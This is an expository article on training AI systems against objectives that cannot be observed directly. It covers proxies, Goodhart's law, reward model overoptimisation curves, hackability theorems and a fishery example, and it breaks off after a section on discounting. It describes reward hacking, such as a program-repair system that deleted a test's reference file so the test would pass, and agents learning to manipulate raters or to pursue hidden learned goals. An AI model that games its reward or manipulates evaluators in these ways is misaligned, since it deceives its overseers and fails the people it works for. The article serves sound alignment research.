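# Training and Evaluating AI Systems Against Objectives That Cannot Be Directly Observed

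## What a latent objective is and why it gives no direct signal

Developers usually train AI systems by optimisation, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the system until a chosen quantity is high. This works well for a game like Go, where the rules determine who has won. Most useful tasks have no comparable measure of success. What the developers want may take years to show, or may be a quality such as helpfulness that nothing measures, so they train and test on something they can measure instead. A *latent objective* is what the developers want when they cannot measure it directly at the time they need to. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity they use in its place.

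An example from software maintenance illustrates much of the difficulty. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that edit and run code on their own) sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of real Python projects. One project was parse_crontab, a library that reads the timetables of the job scheduler cron. The first task was to make it work under Python 3, which lacks the xrange function that the code relied on. The project's own developer had defined xrange and the accepted number types at the top of the file, so that all the code below could use them. The agent rewrote only the few lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later commits from the project's history then added code that used the top-level names.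 When the agent, starting from its own version, had to make the library accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to weekdays. The same agent solved the task when it started from the developer's version.

The comparison favours the developer somewhat, since the later code came from people who already had those definitions in their file. The case is also not typical. Pan and colleagues ran 1,996 later tasks twice, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own, and agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer from their own. But two-thirds of the agent-made starting points already failed some earlier test, and these accounted for most of the gap. In the 619 pairs where the inherited code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better from their own code when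 the earlier tests were also counted (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). So the tests were a fairly good guide to whether the code could be changed again successfully, at least over the short span of three tasks.

Early choices can matter more over longer sequences. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs over three to eight rounds. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later requires support for JavaScript, C++, Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes the Python logic can pass the first round but then have to rewrite it repeatedly. Complexity increased in already complex functions in 77% of runs. That does not by itself show that the code became harder to change, and Pan and colleagues found that none of the six structural properties they measured predicted when an agent's earlier change would hinder the next task.

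In these cases the latent objective is code that stays easy to change, and the test suite is the proxy. A test suite is also a *verifier*, meaning a program or model that scores an output automatically. A verifier gives a *false pass* when it accepts a wrong result and a *false fail* when it rejects a right one. The crontab edit deserved its pass under the task as written, but the pass was false under the wider aim. Detecting this requires a *gold measure*, the most trusted assessment available, which is too slow or expensive to apply to every case and can itself be wrong. An experienced maintainer's review would be a gold measure here, as would a record of how the next two years of changes went. An objective can therefore be latent during training and visible afterwards.

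### How training uses a reward

Reinforcement learning treats a piece of work as a series of steps. At each step *t* the system receives an observation (the contents of a file, say, or the output of a command) and takes an action (an edit, or another command). The *policy* is the trained system regarded as a rule for choosing actions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define it as a mapping from everything observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. The *reward* is a number, r, that arrives at some or all of the steps, and training pushes the system to increase the total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

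R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

In one common family of methods, the algorithm lets the policy make many attempts, compares their total rewards, and changes the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable, then repeats the process with the changed policy. The totals are the only information it uses to compare attempts. If the early crontab tests had supplied the reward, both edits would have earned the same score, and the algorithm would have had no basis for favouring the developer's. The algorithm must also work out which of many actions contributed to the total, which gets harder the later the reward comes after the action that earned it.

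Designers choose where the number comes from, and the simplest source is a program. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats every verifier as a proxy for human intent. For coding tasks, the team built rewards from changes that people had made to public repositories. Each task has a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team first checks that the script fails on the code before the human fix and passes after it.

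The other main source is human preference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which they preferred. From the answers they fitted a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to predict how people would score an output. The model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums over clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

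P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting adjusts the model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, allowing, in this experiment, for a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the predicted rewards as if they were real. People had to judge less than 1% of what the policy did, which makes the method practical, because scoring every action would take a person hundreds or thousands of hours.

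The two sources go wrong in different ways. A program gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run, but it checks only what its author thought to check. A reward model can cover things that nobody knows how to write down, but it predicts the raters' approval, which is itself only a proxy for what the designers want. The approval can be a poor proxy or the prediction can be inaccurate, and either can happen without the other. Leike and colleagues point out that because the reward model is separate from the policy, one can at least ask separately whether the model captured the user's intentions and whether the policy follows the model.

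### Why an objective gives no reading

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a training signal could come from an algorithm, from a human, or, for tasks "beyond human scale", from no source available at the time. Someone choosing a measure will find it more useful to ask what prevents a direct signal, and there are four different obstacles.

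One obstacle is time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the example of economic policy, which people might judge in the very long run by looking at several years of growth. A learning algorithm that needs thousands of scored attempts cannot wait several years for each one. Managing a fishery so that it lasts poses the same problem. These outcomes can be observed, but only long after the decisions that affect them. Designers therefore look for a *surrogate*, a proxy they can observe early and use to predict the late outcome.

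Waiting does not help when no instrument can measure the quality. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hiring tool meant to find good employees. Its designers might choose to represent "employee quality" by past salary, and past salary by the average over the last three years. A person whom earlier employers underpaid would then get a low score however well she worked, and ten more years of salary records would not correct it. Social scientists call such a quality a *construct*. They infer it from several observations because they cannot observe it directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) gives socioeconomic status as a standard example and describes how researchers use a statistical model to link such a construct to data they can collect.

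Other objectives are easy to recognise, but nobody knows how to program them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what formula would identify a scrambled egg, although a person can tell by looking in the pan. They also could not see how to write a reward for a backflip, but they trained a simulated robot to do one using about an hour of human comparisons.

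Human comparisons are no use when the human judge cannot tell good performance from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the example of managing the security of a large computer network, where far too much happens for one person to take in and judge whether an agent is doing the job well. A month without alarms might mean that the defence is sound or that nobody noticed an intruder.

A real objective often involves several of these obstacles at once. For example, advice is supposed to benefit the person who asked for it. Benefit is a construct, much of it shows only months later, no program can check for it, and a person who asked because they did not know the answer may be badly placed to judge the reply. The obstacles are still worth considering separately, because solving one may not solve the others. Paying for more raters would help with the egg but do very little for the network.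 A good early indicator of growth would shorten the wait in economic policy, but it would not make "employee quality" easier to define.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The warning about proxies is older than machine learning. In a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes". He was concerned that governments that steer by a statistic change the behaviour that made it informative. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, borrowing from Keith Hoskin, gave the warning its better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

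The American psychologist Donald Campbell probably stated this idea first, in versions that go back to 1969. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. His example was school achievement tests, which he thought were useful under ordinary teaching but harmful once they became its goal. The distortion matters for AI because the process that the indicator distorts is the training of the system itself.

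*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. How fast a given proxy fails depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how far training or selection has moved behaviour towards a high proxy score. Picking the better of two drafts applies a little pressure, while a long run of reinforcement learning can apply a lot. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which might be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society as long as nobody optimises it. An agent trained to maximise it could learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

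*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the latent objective. A clear example comes from GenProg, a system that repaired programs by simulated evolution. One of its tests compared a program's output with the correct output stored in a file. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. A system can reward hack without understanding or intending anything, as this evolutionary search clearly did. Not every disappointing result counts as reward hacking, however. The crontab edit is at most a borderline case, because it did make the library work under Python 3, as the task required, and failed only to serve the wider aim.

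### Hidden goals and learned goals

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses "latent objective" differently, to mean an additional aim that an agent pursues while still performing its assigned task acceptably. This is almost the reverse of the designers' latent objective, because the agent pursues the aim and the designers never asked for it. A policy can hack its reward without a hidden aim of this kind, as long as the proxy has a gap and there is enough optimisation to find it.

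The other idea is the goal that a model has learned internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider the possibility that training produces a model that itself searches possible plans or outputs for those that score highly by some standard of its own. They call that standard the *mesa-objective*, and they call the criterion used in training the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. In their terms, *outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Most problems with proxies are outer alignment problems.

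Their toy example shows why the two need separate treatment. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, and the agent may have learned either. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may walk competently to the red objects. The reward was correct, so a better proxy would not have prevented the mistake, but training in mazes with doors of several colours might have.

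## Why a measurable reward parts from the objective under optimisation

A proxy can follow the latent objective closely across a system's ordinary behaviour and still mislead once training optimises strongly for it. This can happen in several ways, with different consequences. Errors in the measure may only make the gains smaller than they look, but if the measure leaves out something important, more optimisation can eventually make the system worse.

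### Selection on error

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true value V follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The measurement error X follows the same distribution, independently of V. The score is a proxy for true value, U = V + X. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. On average, half of that, 2.29, is true value and the other half is error. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because its measurement error is large and positive, and the winner usually benefits from both.

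The split is even because V and X vary equally. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. When both averages are zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the winning score would average about 7.25, but only a fifth of that, 1.45, would be true value. A noisier measure therefore raises the winning score while lowering the true value of the option chosen.

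In this case the winner's average true value keeps rising with more selection, from 1.09 with ten candidates to 2.29 with a thousand and about 3.44 with a million. With a thousand candidates, a perfect measure would have found one worth 3.24, so the developer loses some value but still does much better than by picking at random. The main problem is that the score is a poor measure of progress, because it overstates the selected candidate's value by about 2.29 points. Measuring that candidate again with an independent error would correct this on average. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called this effect regressional Goodhart in their 2018 classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates.

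### When the errors are occasionally enormous

The reassuring result depends on how often very large errors occur. If two normal variables sum to 10, each most likely contributed about 5, because a single draw of 10 is far rarer than two draws of 5. High scores are therefore evidence of high value. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so one enormous draw is more likely than two large ones. Financial returns are a standard example. A scoring program with a rare bug that awards a million points would have much the same effect.

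Suppose the true value is still standard normal, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in a thousand draws, while a true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million. The average true value is a little over 1 among candidates that score above 4, about 0.3 among those that score above 10, and about 0.03 among those that score above 100. Mild selection therefore improves the true value, but strict selection picks candidates with very large errors and nearly average true values.

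Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, the true value has a finite average, the error has a heavy tail of a slightly stricter kind, and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. Then, as the acceptance threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average over all candidates, so the benefit of selection disappears in the limit. They also proved a converse for light tails. If the errors are independent of the true value, the probability of large errors falls off faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, then stricter selection raises the expected true value without bound.

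Whether a proxy's error is independent of the true value matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy that scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but scores middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1, with a light-tailed error of standard deviation 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet the most extreme scores come almost entirely from the middling candidates, because their scores vary more, so the selected candidates hardly ever have a true value above 1, however strict the threshold. An evaluator who checked only that the errors averaged zero, or only that they were not heavy-tailed, would miss this.

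It is not yet known whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, and a search for strings with extreme scores found none high enough to produce the catastrophic result. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they concern the tail of the whole score rather than of the error alone, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also think errors and true value are probably not independent in practice.

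### Dimensions that the reward leaves out

More accurate measurement doesn't help when the reward omits part of what the designers want. Suppose *a* is the effort a coding agent puts into passing tests and *b* is the effort it puts into keeping the code easy to change. The objective is √a + √b, so each kind of effort matters but has diminishing returns. The agent has at most 10 units of effort to divide between the two, and only *a* earns a reward.

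| Allocation (a, b) | Reward | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

At (2, 2) the agent has 6 units to spare. Training puts them into *a* without reducing *b*, so the reward and the objective both rise. At (8, 2) the budget is exhausted, and *a* can grow only if *b* shrinks. Each unit moved from *b* to *a* still raises the reward by one point, but it lowers the objective. The last unit moved adds 0.16 to the objective's first term and takes 1 from its second. The objective is highest at (5, 5), where it equals 4.47, but the reward gives the agent no incentive to choose that allocation.

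The final state is still better than the starting state, 3.16 against 2.83. Someone who compared the system only before and after training would correctly conclude that training had helped, but would miss that stopping earlier would have helped much more.

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before it arose in machine learning. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to AI, treating the designer as the employer and the reward model as the performance measure. The damage comes from how the agent divides its effort, not from laziness. In the example above, the objective starts to fall only once the agent is working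 at full capacity.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when such neglect becomes disastrous. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and keeps increasing the proxy's value. If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, as *b* does at 0 in the example above.

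That need not be a disaster, as the example shows. Their main theorem adds two conditions under which it is. First, roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, that is, bounded and closed.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete proxy eventually leaves people's utility below any chosen level. The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. It holds, for example, when utility and resource use both add up across attributes, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resource, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

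One example of the model is a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the recommender optimises this proxy, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair of the four attributes, so the drop does not result from choosing the wrong pair.

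The theorem concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, and its "arbitrarily bad" outcome is possible only if some attribute can become arbitrarily bad. In the square-root example, *b* cannot fall below 0, so the loss is limited. A real objective may resemble either case, depending on how far the neglected quality can fall. If that quality is the tidiness of code, the harm may be limited to a rewrite, but a neglected fish stock can collapse.

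### Can a proxy be safe to optimise without limit?

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the objective but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

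J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are *unhackable*: no change of policy that raises the proxy ever lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless because any difference in proxy score is at least 1 point, so the kitchen's 1 point can cancel the difference but not reverse it.

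This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, while the true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Optimising the proxy therefore selects the first policy, giving up a clean kitchen for a 0.1 higher chance of a clean attic.

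Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes every possible adjustment of their probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so useless for training, or they rank all policies identically. The reasoning is simplest for policies that can choose a whole course of action at random at the start. The best and worst policies can then be mixed in varying proportions, and any other policy matches some mixture in true reward and some mixture in proxy reward. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. If they are always the same, the two rewards rank all policies identically. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered.

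When the set of policies is finite, the conclusion reverses, and there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Choosing among five finished systems is an example. Training a language model is closer to the unrestricted case, because it adjusts probabilities continuously.

The theorem shows only that, for some pair of policies, switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. It does not show that training will make that switch, and a trivial loss of true reward counts as much as a catastrophe. The definition is also symmetrical, so a policy with a low proxy score and an enormous true value can make the pair of rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and that its failure to do so is no cause for concern about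 the dishwashing reward. They state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does rule out proving safety from the form of the proxy alone, without limiting the policies or the optimisation.

A less demanding definition of reward hacking compares the trained system with its starting point. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider a proxy that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues gave. By this definition, the coding agent that moves from (2, 2) to (10, 0) has not hacked its reward, since it ends with more true reward than it started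 with. The definition seems right for deciding whether training was worth doing, but it does not count any of the decline from 4.24 to 3.16 as reward hacking.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model's answers can be optimised against a proxy reward before they stop improving. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised the language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. With the gold model standing in for the true objective, they could measure the normally hidden gap between the objective and the proxy.

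They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, as in the example of the 1,000 candidates. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far each had moved the policy, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, from the starting policy. For a policy π that gives answer y with probability π(y), and a starting policy π₀, it is

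KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 if the policy has not changed. If the new policy always gives one particular answer, which the old policy gave one time in a hundred, it is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from a starting value of 0:

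best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The constant α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. All the gain is gone by d = 5, though reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers. The reinforcement learning curve has the same general shape but bends more slowly. The same constants would put its peak at about d = 55, but the fitted constants differ between the methods, so the two peaks are not comparable.

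Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's.

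These falling curves rule out independent normal errors as the whole explanation, because under such errors the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than readers want. Length might also accompany quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding would raise the score without adding information. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible account. If the reward models they tested are typical and have light tails, the decline probably comes from errors that depend on the true value.

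KL divergence is a convenient scale, but it does not measure harm. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so divergences cannot be compared directly across methods. When rewards are heavy-tailed, the divergence can be very misleading. Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy can give a tiny probability c/t to outcomes worth t points or more. This raises the average reward by about c points or more, however large t is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. Limiting the divergence, a common safeguard, would not prevent this.

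Some methods train the language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, but reports no new experiments on this point.

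The original experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. At first the divergence is the limiting factor and the gain grows with its square root, as Gao and colleagues had found. Eventually the data become the limiting factor, and moving the policy further achieves nothing. It follows that the divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

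Their theory treats the answers' true values as independent normal draws. Under that assumption, they prove an upper limit of this form that applies however the developer uses the data. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, they use a proxy equal to the expected true value given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy cannot lower the expected true value, so the theory explains the rise and the ceiling but not the fall, which requires a proxy that is systematically wrong.

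Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold scores. With error-free labels, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, plain log M did about as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and it did slightly better when they added realistic noise to the labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Slow growth still limits the benefit of more data, since multiplying the data by 500 raised √log M by only 40%.

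All of these studies use a model as the gold measure, so they show how one model's scores diverge from another's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy, but selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down for systems that can actively manipulate the proxy, which they considered their GPT-3 models too weak to do.

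### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang claim to have proved that reward hacking is a structural result of any finite evaluation and not a bug that developers can fix. Their central theorem rests on four axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.

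They regard these as undeniable. The proof also assumes that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. If the designers give quality i the weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the agent's weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it does not. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designers' aims, which the agent has partly absorbed.

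From this they derive that the agent puts no more effort into the uncovered qualities than the ideal allocation would, and usually less, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal. In the square-root example, if all the designers' weights and the reward's weight on *a* are 1 and λ is one half, the agent weights *a* at 1 and *b* at one half, and settles at (8, 2). The objective is then 4.24, compared with an ideal of 4.47 and a starting value of 2.83. The theorem holds, since *b* gets less than its ideal 5 units, but the agent has still reached 95% of the ideal value and improved on the starting value by half. "Inevitable" here means that the outcome is imperfect, not that training on the proxy makes things worse. The latter is what Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan mean by reward hacking and what most people would worry about.

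The proof also assumes that some qualities carry no weight in the reward, which is a stronger assumption than the second axiom's requirement that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality. Suppose quality has two dimensions of equal value and the evaluation reports only their sum. This evaluation satisfies the axiom, but training on it causes no distortion because the sum is exactly what the designers want. Evaluations often do give some qualities no weight, as the crontab tests illustrate, but this depends on the particular evaluation, and developers can partly change it.

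Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows without bound as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent can combine them well or badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. Evaluation effort that grows in proportion to the number of tools therefore covers a shrinking share of the dimensions. The count seems plausible, but it gives every dimension equal weight. If most pairs hardly affect the result, an evaluation could ignore them and lose little. Wang and Huang propose a good test, giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities nobody evaluates get worse, but they report no such experiment.

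Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect training guarantee that a model will not fully satisfy even a correct objective, and that nobody can translate human intentions perfectly into a formal objective. Both points are hard to dispute, but an inevitable discrepancy is not necessarily harmful, and the cases above suggest when a proxy remains useful despite its faults.

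If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, selecting harder on the proxy continues to raise the true value. Leaving qualities out of the proxy does little damage if training cannot affect them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when utility rises, as in the move from (2, 2) to (8, 2), where only the measured attribute changes. Omissions also do less damage when the same effort improves several qualities. Wang and Huang concede that if careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, rewarding accuracy will also bring some coherence. They also acknowledge that their theorem does not apply where the evaluation covers every quality that matters, which formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) can sometimes achieve. A proxy that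 will eventually fail can still be worth optimising until the true value peaks.

The last case requires some idea of where the peak lies. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The best-of-n experiment is a partial counterexample, since a curve chosen using results from mild optimisation correctly predicted the results of much stronger optimisation. But fitting such a curve takes many gold scores. Developers can buy those for short answers that people can judge. For a fishery, the equivalent would be many completed histories of fish stocks under different policies, including policies nobody has tried.

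## Writing down a long-run objective such as sustainability

People who ask for a sustainable fishery usually don't say what should last, for how long, or how much of today's catch they would give up. Training an AI system requires a formula for the objective, and whoever writes it answers those questions, knowingly or not. A small made-up fishery shows how much depends on the answers.

The waters can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. Each year the fleet takes its catch and leaves S tonnes behind, which then grow by

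G(S) = 0.5 × S × (1 − S/1000)

tonnes before the next season. Growth is slow when few fish remain to breed, and slow again when the stock is near capacity. It peaks at S = 500, where it is 125 tonnes, so a fleet that always leaves 500 can take 125 tonnes a year indefinitely. The stock starts at capacity. Suppose an AI system sets the catch for ten years and earns one point per tonne.

| Plan | Year 1 | Years 2 to 9, each | Year 10 | Total catch | Stock left |
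| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take everything at once | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always leave 500 | 500 | 125 | 125 | 1,625 | 500 |
| Leave 500, then take everything in year 10 | 500 | 125 | 625 | 2,125 | 0 |

No plan can beat the last one. Over the ten years,

total catch = starting stock + total growth − stock left at the end,

and the stock cannot grow by more than 125 tonnes in any of the nine intervals between catches. The maximum is therefore 1,000 + 9 × 125 = 2,125, with nothing left. For nine years the system has a good reason to look after the fish, because fish in the water produce more fish. In the tenth year every tonne it leaves costs it a point.

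### The end of the episode

The same thing happens in ordinary reinforcement learning, where training is often divided into *episodes*, runs of limited length after which the environment resets. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated hopping robot that was trained with access to the time remaining. It hopped forward efficiently, then threw itself forward as time ran out to gain a little more distance, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

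Hiding the clock helps only partly. Suppose the fishery manager cannot tell which year it is and has to leave the same stock every time. The best ten-year total then comes from leaving about 389 tonnes, which yields 1,681. That stock is much better than an empty sea but still below 500, because the manager gains from running the stock down a little before the end, even without knowing when the end will come. Pardo and colleagues point out that, for an agent without a clock, a time limit is like a random chance of stopping. The match is exact here, since 389 tonnes is also the best stock to leave if the fishery has no fixed end but each year has a one-in-ten chance of being the last.

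### Discounting

A constant chance of stopping has the same effect on total reward as a discount factor, the number γ that makes later rewards count for less. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes two situations in which a discount factor is part of the problem itself. In the first, 1 − γ is the probability that something outside the agent's control ends the process at each step. In the second, people value early rewards more than late ones, and (1 − γ)/γ is the interest rate. When neither applies, the discount factor is artificial. Designers may still want one because the undiscounted total of an endless stream of rewards can be infinite, and infinite totals can't be used to rank policies.

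For the fishery, let i be the yearly interest rate. Leaving one more tonne in the water gives up one tonne now and returns 1 + G′(S) tonnes next year, where G′(S) = 0.5 − S/1000 is the extra growth from that tonne. Leaving it pays as long as G′(S) is greater than i, so the best stock to leave is

S = 1000 × (0.5 − i), or zero if i is 0.5 or more.

| Yearly rate | Discount factor per year | Best stock to leave | Catch in later years |
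| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.909 | 400 | 120 |
| 30% | 0.769 | 200 | 80 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

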